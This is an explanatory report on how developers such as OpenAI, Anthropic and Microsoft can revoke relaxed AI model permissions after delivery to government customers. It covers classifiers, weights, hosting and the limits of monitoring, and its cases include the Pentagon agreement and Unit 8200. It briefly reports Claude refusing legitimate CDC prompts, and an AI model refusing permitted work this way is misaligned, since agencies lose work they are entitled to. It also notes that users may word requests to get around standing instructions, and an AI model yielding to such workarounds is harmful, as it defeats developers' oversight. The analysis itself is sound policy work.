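# Revoking relaxed AI model permissions after delivery to government customers

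## Where a relaxed permission sits and what it takes to withdraw it

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell large language models, programs that answer written requests in prose or computer code, to both the public and governments. They limit the public versions by training the models to decline certain requests, running filters around them and publishing rules on what customers may do. Some government agencies have lawful work that these limits would block, and a developer may loosen the limits for them. A relaxed permission is any change that lets a government customer get help that the developer's public model would refuse or its public rules would forbid. Revocation means withdrawing that permission after the customer has begun to use it, so that the earlier limit applies again in practice.

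Whether a developer can withdraw a relaxed permission depends mostly on where it made the change and who runs the machines that hold the model. In an invented case, a national cyber-defence agency collects malicious software from the computers of hospitals and power companies. Its analysts want to give a captured program to a model and ask how the program spreads, what it encrypts and which server it reports to. The developer's public model refuses because the same explanation could help somebody build a copy. In practice, Anthropic warns that its filters may interrupt malware analysis on its public models, and it runs the *Cyber Verification Program* for vetted security professionals who need fewer interruptions.

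### Four places to loosen a limit

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a ruling in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, describes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect and sometimes block harmful activity as it happens, and binds users to a usage policy. A developer can loosen a limit in any of these layers, or in the settings that decide how they apply to a particular customer.

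A usage policy is contract text. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to create or distribute malware but leaves room for authorised security research. Anthropic may also sign contracts with certain government customers that fit the restrictions to their public mission and legal authorities. Its terms require federal agencies that buy through a reseller to comply with the policy as a condition of using the service. In the invented case, the developer writes the agency a letter that permits malware analysis, and revokes the permission by withdrawing the letter in whatever way the contract allows. Sending or withdrawing the letter doesn't change any files on any computer.

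For the same reason, the letter alone may not get the analysts their answer. If the model has learned to refuse questions about malware, it will refuse even an analyst who holds written permission. In 2025, the general commercial Claude likewise refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, despite the agency's legitimate mission. According to the court, Anthropic then worked with outside partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's purposes.

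Configuration means the settings outside the model: standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation, permissions attached to an account, and the thresholds at which filters act. Here the developer could mark the agency's account as cleared for malware analysis. OpenAI works this way in Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, which accepts applications from governments. According to OpenAI's overview of the programme, approval alone does not relax access. An administrator on the customer's side must enable the relaxed access for chosen users or projects, and it is off by default in Codex, OpenAI's coding app.

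Undoing a configuration change means putting the old value back. OpenAI tells customers who reach its models through their own software that a change in a project's Daybreak access can take up to about 15 minutes to take effect. OpenAI can restore the limit by withdrawing its approval, and the customer's administrator can do so by turning the setting off.

The third place is the classifier, a separate model that scores requests or answers and can flag or block them. For the agency, the developer might raise the score at which the classifier blocks a question about malware, or install a version that is better at telling analysis from attack. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes such an arrangement, in which vetted defenders met fewer classifier-based refusals when they analysed malware, while safeguards still blocked credential theft and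 the deployment of malware. The developer can withdraw the permission by restoring the old threshold or reinstating the old classifier, without changing the main model, which was also left unchanged when the permission was granted.

OpenAI distinguishes system-level messages, which block, slow or reroute a request, from model-level refusals, in which the model responds but declines to help. Loosening a classifier removes some system-level messages but leaves model-level refusals in place. It also leaves the contract unchanged. Anthropic tells customers with reduced blocking that the usage policy still applies in full.

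The last place a relaxed permission can sit is in the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. To relax a limit there, the developer trains the model further on examples that teach it to explain malicious programs it used to decline to explain, which produces a second set of weights. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced a model of this kind, GPT‑5.4‑Cyber. OpenAI made it less likely to refuse legitimate security work and trained it to examine compiled software for malware without the source code. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber followed in May 2026. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that OpenAI is offering the newest model in the line, GPT‑6 Cyber, first to a limited number of customers with extra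 identity checks and monitoring.

An OpenAI demonstration shows that loosening a model's classifiers and training a model to be more permissive can lead to different behavior. With loosened classifiers, the ordinary GPT‑5.5 wrote a working attack on a published software flaw so that a defender could test a repair. When OpenAI then asked for a test of that attack against a live target, GPT‑5.5 declined and offered defensive checks. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive rather than more capable, built the attack tool and tried it on a test service.

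To restore the old refusals, the developer has to replace the model's weights with either the ordinary version or a newly trained one. The court accepted Anthropic's evidence that Claude models cannot be updated like conventional software, and that Anthropic must instead train a new model, which completely replaces the old one. It also accepted that a deployed model is static, so a relaxation will not wear off with time.

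Suppose the developer gave the agency both the permission letter and a retrained model, and later cancels the letter. If an analyst submits another captured program the next morning, the model will explain it just as it did the day before, because its weights haven't changed. The agency is now in breach of contract and the developer may have legal remedies, but the developer may not learn of the breach. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the usage policy for the Pentagon's work with Claude a "purely contractual limit", one that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce and no direct way to monitor.

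A developer that hosts the retrained model and still controls the path between it and the analyst can withdraw the permission without changing the weights. An answer gets through only when the configuration, the classifier and the weights all allow it, so the developer can put a strict classifier in front of the retrained model or send the agency's requests to the ordinary model. The first method works only as well as the classifier does. With either method, the permissive weights still exist, and a change of settings would bring them back into use.

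### Whose machines the model runs on

Every technical remedy so far requires access to some machine, and the delivery mode determines who has it.

| Delivery mode | Who runs the machines | How a change reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor-hosted service | The developer, or a supplier whose infrastructure the developer can control | The developer changes the settings, classifiers or weights itself |
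| Partner-run government cloud | A cloud company, on systems approved for government work | The developer supplies the change and the cloud company puts it into effect |
| Classified or air-gapped cloud | A cleared operator, on a network cut off from outside ones | The operator accepts the change and brings it in |
| On-premises installation | The agency, on machines it owns or controls | The agency installs the change, with or without an outside connection |
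| Openly downloadable weights | Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware | Each holder decides whether to replace the copy |

The modes overlap, and we can infer little from the word "cloud" about how much control a developer keeps after delivery. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only agreement with the Pentagon under which OpenAI continues to run and update its own classifiers. Anthropic, by contrast, cannot reach Claude Gov on classified networks.

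When a model runs on a partner's cloud, the partner and the developer each have some control over access. Amazon Bedrock is a service through which Amazon's cloud division, AWS, runs other companies' models for its customers. AWS deploys those models in accounts that the companies supplying them cannot enter, according to its *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. In *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS also reserves the power to suspend a customer's access to any model or to the whole service. The developer keeps some control by approving customers. A customer whom Anthropic has approved links its AWS account in Anthropic's portal and turns on the access level there. Anthropic cautions that changes can take some time to reach the account.

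A developer also sees less of how its model is used when customers get access through a partner. OpenAI gave this as a reason for restricting its permissive models on third-party platforms, where it may know less about the user, the environment and the purpose of a request. Anthropic's verification programme requires human review of automated safety warnings by default. Bedrock does not yet support this, so Anthropic offers the programme there only to a narrower group of customers. A developer that cannot see how an agency uses a relaxed permission will have trouble telling when to withdraw it, even if it has the power to do so.

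A relaxed permission is hardest to withdraw when anyone can download the model's weights. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) set out the measures a developer can take when a model proves dangerous after release in *Deployment corrections*. They excluded open-source models because restrictions on them would be "largely unenforceable". They also urged developers to take care wherever a partner has access to the weights. That warning covers a government customer with a private copy, even if nobody else can download the model.

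### Restoring the limit or ending the service

A developer that wants to stop the malware analysis can restore the old limit or end the agency's service. If it restores the limit, the agency's model will refuse to analyse captured programs but will still summarise incident reports and review code. If it ends the service, the agency loses those uses as well. Only restoring the limit is revocation in the full sense, because it brings back the situation before the relaxation.

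OpenAI removed relaxed access from individual Daybreak accounts affected by a fault in its verification process. It invited the holders to reapply, without promising approval. OpenAI notes that losing relaxed access does not delete a user's ChatGPT account or existing conversations. Anthropic likewise keeps the right to review, narrow or withdraw a grant under its verification programme. Its general enforcement powers are less targeted. If it suspects a breach of its usage policy, it may warn the customer or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access. Suspension and termination also stop permitted work.

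O'Brien and colleagues arranged a developer's options on a similar scale, from blocking particular users and capping requests, through filtering outputs and prohibiting certain applications, to shutting the model down. Shutdown, they argued, is the option most likely to break whatever customers have built on the model, and it can cost the developer money and damage its reputation. The pressure against it grows as customers come to depend on the system. An agency responding to an attack on hospitals would be hard to cut off, and a developer with no narrower option might well tolerate a misused permission for longer than it would like.

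Customers can keep a relaxed permission after a permissive model is retired if they have approval for a newer one. OpenAI, for example, will remove GPT‑5.5‑Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, but advises its users to move to the most capable cyber model available to them.

### Four questions for each case

The cases differ in their contracts and technical setup, but the same four questions apply to each: who can make the change, whose consent it needs, how long it takes, and whether the relaxed version still exists afterward.

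Who can withdraw a relaxed permission depends on who has access to the machines, and a contractual right does not provide that access. The contract can also limit what a developer may do without consent. A developer with the technical means to tighten a filter may have promised not to use them, or may need an operator to accept a new model before it runs. O'Brien and colleagues advised developers to prepare for this by writing restrictions and shutdowns into their contracts as steps they may take. Changing an account setting can take minutes, while replacing a model takes far longer because somebody must train, test and install the new one. If a permissive copy remains in the agency's hands, it can go back into use after the developer believes the matter is closed.

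If the retrained malware model runs on a vendor-hosted service, the developer can withdraw the permission alone by sending the agency's requests to the ordinary model. It needs no consent beyond what the contract requires, and the switch could take minutes. The permissive weights stay on the developer's machines until the developer deletes them, but the agency cannot use them there.

When the same model runs on the agency's own servers, the agency must agree to withdraw the permission, and its administrators make the change on their own schedule. The relaxed version remains in every copy they keep, including backups, and the developer cannot independently verify how many copies exist.

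## OpenAI's cloud-only agreement with the Pentagon

In June 2025, OpenAI agreed to develop AI prototypes for the Pentagon in a deal worth up to $200 million. The deal was an other transaction agreement, a type of federal agreement exempt from most standard procurement rules. An OpenAI official told Breaking Defense (2025) that every military use still had to follow the company's ordinary usage policies, which prohibited using its models to develop or use weapons.

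On 27 February 2026, OpenAI signed a much broader version of its agreement with the Pentagon. It extended the work to the Pentagon's classified networks and allowed the military to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". This is a relaxed permission because the earlier terms forbade many things that armed forces lawfully do. Of the Pentagon's known agreements for classified networks, this one appears to leave the developer the most technical control, and therefore the best chance of revoking a permission.

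### The controls OpenAI kept

OpenAI described the agreement in a statement on 28 February and added to it on 2 March. It named three uses that it would not support, which it calls its red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

The models run only in the cloud. OpenAI will not install them on edge devices, computers in the field such as those aboard a drone. Every request therefore goes to a data centre, where OpenAI can put filters between the user and the model. OpenAI also argues that the restriction rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model on board.

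OpenAI runs its safety stack (its name for the safeguards around a deployed model, including classifiers) in the data centre, and claims "full discretion" over it. The company expects to verify for itself that the Pentagon respects the red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers. The power to update them matters most for revocation, because with only the original classifiers, OpenAI could never block a use that they let through.

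OpenAI also promised to send engineers with security clearances to work alongside the military, and to keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop". The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* gives some detail on the engineers, based on more than 400 pages of contract papers that the news outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Under the amendment of 27 February, the engineers will help government staff install and use the system, and may work at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations. They might notice a misuse that a classifier misses, but The Intercept mentions no power for them to stop a particular use.

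OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government breaks the terms. A military unit that keeps to lawful uses outside the red lines hasn't broken them, so OpenAI couldn't terminate on this ground just because it regretted granting a permission.

The contract's wording is also narrower than OpenAI's red lines in at least one place. OpenAI's public limit covers any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the clause it published forbids the model to direct them independently only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI says the contract fixes these laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes could not widen the permission. The published clause gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 25 January 2023, but not for the general phrase about law and policy.

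If OpenAI builds a classifier around its own limit, which prohibits more than the contract does, the classifier could block a request that the contract allows. OpenAI would defend the block by citing its discretion over the safety stack, and the Pentagon would cite its right to every lawful use. OpenAI has publicly quoted the clauses on permitted uses, which support the Pentagon's side, but has only paraphrased whatever clause gives it control over the safety stack. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how firm that control is or whether it comes with conditions.

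OpenAI signed the agreement before all of its safeguards were ready. Fortune (2026) reported on 2 March that OpenAI would enforce its red lines partly through technical systems it still planned to build.

### Tightening a permission step by step

In a hypothetical case, OpenAI allows a military cyber unit to use one of its models on a classified network to write attack code and test the Pentagon's own systems for weak points. OpenAI then learns that somebody in the unit is using the code elsewhere, and it wants the model to stop writing attack code without cutting off the unit's other work.

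OpenAI could start by lowering the classifier's blocking threshold. If requests for attack code typically score 0.7 and the threshold is 0.9, they get through. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would block the unit's next such request, but also any harmless request that scores above 0.6, perhaps including a question about how a captured virus spreads. To avoid that, OpenAI could train a new classifier that separates the two kinds of request better, which would take longer. The published terms support both changes, because each is an update to a classifier. OpenAI's right to make these updates without asking the Pentagon is inferred from its claim of full discretion and isn't stated in the terms.

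A standing instruction to decline requests for attack code would be quicker to write than a classifier, but less dependable, since it works only if the model follows it and a determined user may find wording that gets around it. OpenAI's statement doesn't mention standing instructions. The inference that OpenAI can change them assumes that they are part of the safety stack.

An account flag would be the most precise tool, because OpenAI could mark the unit as no longer approved for attack code without affecting any other unit. To do that, OpenAI would have to control the accounts, or at least be able to tell which unit sent a request, and the published terms give it neither power. On a classified network the Pentagon probably manages the accounts itself, because it decides who may log in. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) offers a hint of this, though it concerns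 GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified AI tools. Preparing a model for the portal included keeping track of users and their individual security conditions, according to a former defence official who had worked on such tests.

If OpenAI had trained the permission into the weights, it could revoke it by sending the cyber unit's requests to a version of the model that still refuses to write attack code. There is little published evidence that the agreement allows this. OpenAI promised not to supply "guardrails off" models or models without safety training, and it expects its researchers to help improve the systems over time, but neither statement establishes a right to withdraw a model that the Pentagon already uses. The swap could be fast if the stricter model were already running on the same network. Otherwise, somebody would have to bring it in and test it.

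OpenAI hasn't published how long any of these changes would take on a classified network. The 15 minutes it quotes for some Daybreak settings is for its own commercial service and may not apply to a classified network. It also hasn't said what would happen to a permissive model after it was replaced. In a cloud deployment, the Pentagon's users can get answers without having the weights, but the weights must still be stored on a server, and whoever runs that server might be able to keep a copy.

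### The CDC's refused prompts

In 2025, Anthropic worked to stop the commercial version of Claude from refusing prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which is some evidence that a developer can change permissions on a hosted model while a government agency is using it. The work did not involve Claude Gov, the version Anthropic built for national security users. An email quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the matter as "now almost resolved", which suggests that the fix took more than one step.

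Anthropic loosened a limit here, so the case is only indirect evidence for revocation. The court did not identify the setting, filter or model that Anthropic changed. If it was a setting or a filter, Anthropic could later have used the same control to restore the refusals. Anthropic also needed help from outside partners, so a developer may depend on other companies even with an ordinary hosted model.

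Refusals can also hurt a developer politically. When Anthropic sued over its exclusion from government work, the government's lawyers repeatedly cited the CDC episode in their briefs. The court found no sign that the CDC itself thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or carelessly, or that it was unhappy with the solution. A developer that deliberately tightened a filter on a military customer could expect a harsher reaction.

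### Who runs the classified cloud

OpenAI runs its safety stack but does not own all the infrastructure beneath it. On 17 March 2026 it announced a deal to sell its models to US defence and other government agencies through Amazon's AWS for classified and unclassified work. *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit* (Sriram, 2026) reported that the deal lets OpenAI support the Pentagon under the February agreement. Amazon therefore probably operates at least part of the classified cloud.

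Other companies may also operate some of the cloud. OpenAI had earlier changed its agreement with Microsoft so that it could sell to national security customers through rival clouds, though Microsoft remained a possible host. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, to deploy their technology on its classified networks.

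Amazon's commercial Bedrock service keeps model developers out of the accounts that hold their models. If the classified deployment followed the same pattern, OpenAI would have to hand each new classifier to Amazon for installation. OpenAI's description of a stack "that we run" suggests a more direct arrangement, perhaps with its cleared engineers making changes from inside the network. Neither company has publicly explained how updates are installed in the classified deployment.

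They haven't said whether the Pentagon must approve updates either. Indirect evidence suggests that it must approve new models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that whenever Anthropic supplies a new Claude model, cloud providers and the Pentagon test it before anyone may use it in operations. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises that testing. The Pentagon would have little reason to be less careful with a new OpenAI model.

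A first approval can take months, as OpenAI found on the unclassified side. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom ChatGPT for the portal on 9 February. In June an OpenAI official expected it to arrive in early July, but the Pentagon launched it, as ChatGPT Mil, on 31 August. According to Nextgov, the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment for such a model, while the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers might get in or the model might get out. A defence official told Nextgov that engineers had kept the military version separate from the commercial one, so a stricter filter on the public ChatGPT would not automatically apply to it.

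Those months went into a whole new system, and updating a working one should take less time. A classifier might also face lighter checks than a new model, or none, since it reads requests and answers but doesn't write them. But a faulty classifier can interrupt military work, as a faulty model can, so the Pentagon would have a reason to insist on testing. On the available evidence, OpenAI can probably decide alone what its classifiers should block, but how quickly a new one takes effect may depend on Amazon and the Pentagon.

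### Changing the contract after signing

OpenAI and the Pentagon rewrote part of the agreement within days. Critics had noticed that its surveillance limits covered only "private information", which, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*, left out location records, browsing histories and financial details that the government can buy from data brokers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, approached Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to rework the text. By 2 March they had agreed on language that forbids deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with purchased data. The Pentagon also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use OpenAI's services under the deal. Altman said serving them would require "a follow-on modification" to the contract.

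OpenAI narrowed a permission after signing, at least on paper, though probably before the military had made much use of it. It needed the Pentagon's consent, and got it while public criticism was putting pressure on both of them. Axios noted that they had not yet formally signed the new wording. The procurement database HigherGov lists a modification to the agreement dated 31 March 2026 and an end date extended by a year to June 2027, but doesn't describe what changed. As of early December, no amendment made since September 2026 appears to be public.

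OpenAI can change its own policies without the Pentagon's consent. In July 2026 it published principles for its national security work, under which it may "narrow, suspend, or end a partnership" over "sustained or systemic misalignment" with the partner. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) confirms that the principles apply to OpenAI's existing Pentagon work. Narrowing a partnership is closer to revoking permissions than ending it is. But the principles are company policy, so they can't give OpenAI rights against the Pentagon that the contract lacks.

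### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

All of this assumes that the model on the classified network refuses roughly what OpenAI's other models refuse, and that any extra permission or limit comes from OpenAI's filters. A document that the Pentagon released in the lawsuit raises doubts about that. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a version of the contract, labelled P00003, under which OpenAI was to test, evaluate and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The document gives no figure for "minimal" and doesn't list the requests that the models should accept.

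OpenAI denies agreeing to this. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, called the document an earlier draft from the Pentagon. He said that OpenAI had rejected the language, that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it, and that the signed contract does not contain it.

Several facts are hard to reconcile with that account. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. Both sides signed a separate paper on 6 February 2026 indicating that OpenAI accepted the contents of an expanded P00003 that day. When The Intercept asked whether the released document was the final one, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said it was.

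The lawyer withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and promised the correct one without giving a date. A Pentagon official suggested that The Intercept might have received a draft but couldn't explain how the mistake had happened. The Pentagon's spokesperson later said that the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

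OpenAI and the Pentagon now give the same account, and government offices do sometimes release the wrong file. The signed paper of 6 February doesn't disprove it, since two drafts could have carried the same label. But OpenAI and the Pentagon could settle the question by publishing the final text, and they have not. Their denials also concern a particular phrase. The amendment of 27 February keeps the heading about testing and refining Mission Models, and the government blacked out everything beneath it. OpenAI may have agreed to build models that refuse less often, described in different words. This could be consistent with its public promise, since a model can have safety training and still refuse far less than the public version.

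Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means few safeguards or none. But the phrase could also mean something milder. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when asked to help rank targets for drone strikes, and a military planner would constantly run into refusals of that kind. The Pentagon may have wanted a model that answers ordinary military questions and still refuses others.

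How a Mission Model's permission could be revoked depends on where it would be stored. If OpenAI reduced the refusals by training, the permission is in the weights, and restoring the refusals would mean replacing the model. OpenAI has published little support for that step.

The government also blacked out a section headed "System Oversight" in the February amendment. It may contain the rules on who can see the military's requests, who can change a filter and who must agree. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received on Google's and xAI's agreements, but this is weak evidence that the companies' terms differ, because the government had not yet released those two companies' contracts for classified networks.

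### "Safety theater" and layered safeguards

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in an internal memo he wrote the day OpenAI signed it, and described much of the public messaging about it as lies. The memo later leaked, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted these remarks in its ruling but did not include a technical argument for them. Amodei was writing about a rival, hours after the Pentagon had said it would cut ties with Anthropic over the limits the company wanted to keep.

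OpenAI argues that several safeguards together are stronger than a usage policy alone. It says other developers removed or weakened their technical safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on contract terms. In OpenAI's arrangement, a request must also pass a filter, and cleared staff may learn of it. This arrangement is better for revocation, because a developer that runs its own classifiers can at least try to tighten them. Anthropic has no such control over Claude Gov on classified networks.

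The classifiers may not detect a forbidden use. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune that US agencies can legally buy personal data in bulk, and that analysing it with AI can amount to mass surveillance. The new contract language addresses purchased data. But if an agency submits a table of locations and asks the model to find patterns, the classifier may have no information about whose locations they are or how the agency got them. The same request could be legitimate foreign intelligence work or a breach of the contract, and a stricter threshold would block it in either case.

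OpenAI's later statements have also put less weight on its own role as a check. In February it expected to verify independently that the Pentagon kept within the red lines. In the principles it published in July, OpenAI accepted that its "visibility may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings. It called for government officials to oversee high-risk uses, with misuse classifiers and audit logs as additional tools where the risk warrants them. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), published in August, OpenAI went further and declared that it does not and should not oversee the government. OpenAI might still run every classifier it described in February, but if it sees less of what the military does, it will have fewer chances to learn that a permission needs tightening.

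Khlaaf objects to companies setting these limits at all. She told The Intercept that private corporations are gaining power over "determinations in warfare that are ultimately state obligations", including the guardrails that constrain a state's military. Her objection applies whether a developer relaxes a limit or restores it. If OpenAI tightened a classifier during a military operation, an unelected company would be deciding what the armed forces could do with the tool.

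She is also uncomfortable with a model that has few safeguards. She doesn't trust developers to report the risks of their own products and would prefer independent assessment. An outside body with access to the classified system could check whether OpenAI's filters work and whether a change to them was justified, but neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has announced one for this agreement. For now, OpenAI's power to tighten a permission depends on filters that outsiders cannot inspect and on contract terms that the government has blacked out.

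## Microsoft's suspension of services to an Israeli military unit

In September 2025, Microsoft cut off a unit within Israel's Ministry of Defense from some of its cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft did not name the unit, but press reports identified it as Unit 8200, an intelligence agency roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. Yuval Abraham (2025), a journalist who reported on the unit's use of Microsoft's cloud, knew of no earlier case since the war in Gaza began of a major US technology company revoking the Israeli army's access to a product.

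Microsoft hadn't formally relaxed its rules for Unit 8200. It calls its relationship with the ministry a standard commercial one, and its standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, so it was enforcing an existing limit. But a vendor could revoke a relaxed permission on a hosted service the same way, by disabling the customer's subscriptions. Much more is public about this case than about OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, including how Microsoft learned of the problem and how the customer responded.

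Microsoft made one exception for Israel in the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, when it went beyond its commercial agreements to help the government rescue hostages. It approved some requests and denied others, and limited this support to certain services and a certain period. A vendor that sets an end date in advance doesn't have to justify a revocation later, though it still has to turn off the access on that date.

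### The allegations about Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* drew on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources, and on internal Microsoft documents leaked to the Guardian. The unit's own servers had room for the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. After its commander met Microsoft's chief executive in late 2021, Microsoft engineers helped it build a separate, customised area of Azure that could hold the calls of millions of people.

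The military also used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and text messages, according to the reporting summarised in Daily Sabah's *Microsoft curbs some services to Israel over mass Gaza surveillance*. It then checked the results against its own AI systems for choosing targets. Three Israeli intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the unit's collection of calls had helped plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

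Sources put the recordings at up to 8,000 terabytes. The leaked documents suggest that the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data in the Netherlands by July 2025, but the reporters couldn't tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

Microsoft said it had not known of any surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. The Israeli military first said that its dealings with companies were legally supervised. After publication, it denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data. That denial is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft later found.

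### Investigating without reading the customer's files

Microsoft had already reviewed the ministry's use of its technology, both internally and through an outside firm. Microsoft (2025) announced in May that the reviewers had found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms, or that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read company documents. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

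On 15 August, nine days after the Guardian's story, Microsoft announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an outside consulting firm. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, explained the method to employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025). To protect the customer's privacy, the investigators would examine only Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and would not open the ministry's files.

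In these records, the investigators found evidence of the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. This evidence can support an allegation of mass surveillance, but it can't establish what the recordings contain. A customer that stores thousands of terabytes of audio and pays for a lot of translation might be intercepting a whole population's calls or archiving foreign radio broadcasts. The Guardian's sources supplied the missing information about the recordings. Smith thanked the newspaper and acknowledged that some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

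Microsoft therefore disabled the services without full proof. It had evidence for "elements of" the Guardian's reporting, and Covington had not yet finished. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company gave the ministry's representatives a chance to show that their use of the disabled services had complied with its terms. This put some of the burden of proof on the customer, which could read its own files. Microsoft hasn't disclosed what the ministry offered in reply, if anything. Covington's factual findings did not change, and The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) noted that nobody had established exactly what the military kept on Azure.

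### What Microsoft switched off

Microsoft told Israeli officials what it had found about six weeks after the first story, according to a Guardian report that the Irish Examiner reprinted as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Smith announced the cut-off on 25 September, fifty days after that first story. Microsoft discussed the decision with the ministry but did not need its consent.

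Microsoft hasn't said how long it took to disable the services once it had decided to. A cloud provider can usually disable an account quickly, so most of the fifty days probably went into deciding whether to do it. The unit had reportedly been storing calls on Azure since 2022, so the delay was much longer if measured from the start of the alleged misuse.

Microsoft disabled "specified" subscriptions, including their cloud storage and AI services. A subscription is an account through which a customer uses and pays for a group of Azure services. Internal Microsoft data linked several of the subscriptions to Unit 8200, according to reporting that Daily Sabah summarised. Microsoft hasn't published a list of the disabled subscriptions or named the AI services.

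Microsoft could choose which individual subscriptions to suspend, so it could leave most of its business with the ministry alone. Its cybersecurity work for Israel continued. According to its final report, published in June 2026, Microsoft was still supplying the ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI services, including translation. The ministry also kept its Windows and Office licences, according to *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes.

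Microsoft ended service under the subscriptions it disabled, rather than restoring refusals in a model. It announced no change to its transcription or translation models, which, like OpenAI's classifiers, would have had little way to detect how a customer obtained its data. If another unit with a working subscription had uploaded the same recordings, the models would presumably have translated them.

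Microsoft's limit therefore depends on finding the right accounts. Globes reported that the company later investigated other military units. In May 2026, Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* reported that Microsoft's global leaders apparently feared that other bodies were also secretly breaking its terms, and that the local branch knew or ignored it.

Disabling a whole subscription can also stop work unrelated to the misuse. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* described a possible example in October 2026. US prosecutors have charged Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza, over the attacks of 7 October 2023. Their evidence includes copies of six recordings of phone calls from that day, which Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet, gave to the FBI. In a document for the FBI, a Shin Bet representative wrote that Israeli authorities had been unable to access the original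 recordings since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the cloud services that held them. Al-Muhtadi has asked the court to stop the authentication of the copies. According to The Yeshiva World, there was no known ruling on his request, and the copies may still be usable.

### What the suspension could not reach

Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August story, more than a month before Microsoft suspended services. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment. In its final report, Microsoft mentioned a planned move to a competitor, but attributed the account to public reporting and didn't confirm it.

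All Israel News cited Israeli radio journalist Doron Kadosh as saying that the unit had prepared for the partial ban and was continuing its operations. Other reports said the unit had made additional backups in advance. If the Shin Bet's document is accurate, these preparations did not cover everything. The unit may have left some recordings behind, or it may have kept copies that are good enough for an analyst but not for a court that wants the original.

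Microsoft could hardly have stopped the unit from moving its data by acting sooner. By 15 August, when Microsoft announced its review, the unit might already have copied what it wanted, so disabling the subscriptions that day could have been too late. Microsoft would have had to freeze the storage on the day the story appeared, before checking any of the claims. Investigating openly also gives a customer time to copy its files.

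The AI services were different, because the unit could not move them to another provider. It had received transcripts and translations from models on Microsoft's machines, but not the models' weights. After the cut-off, it could keep its existing transcripts, but it needed another supplier to process new calls. Transcription and translation are common commercial services, so the loss may not have disrupted its work for long. A customer that depended on a model with no close substitute would have more trouble replacing it.

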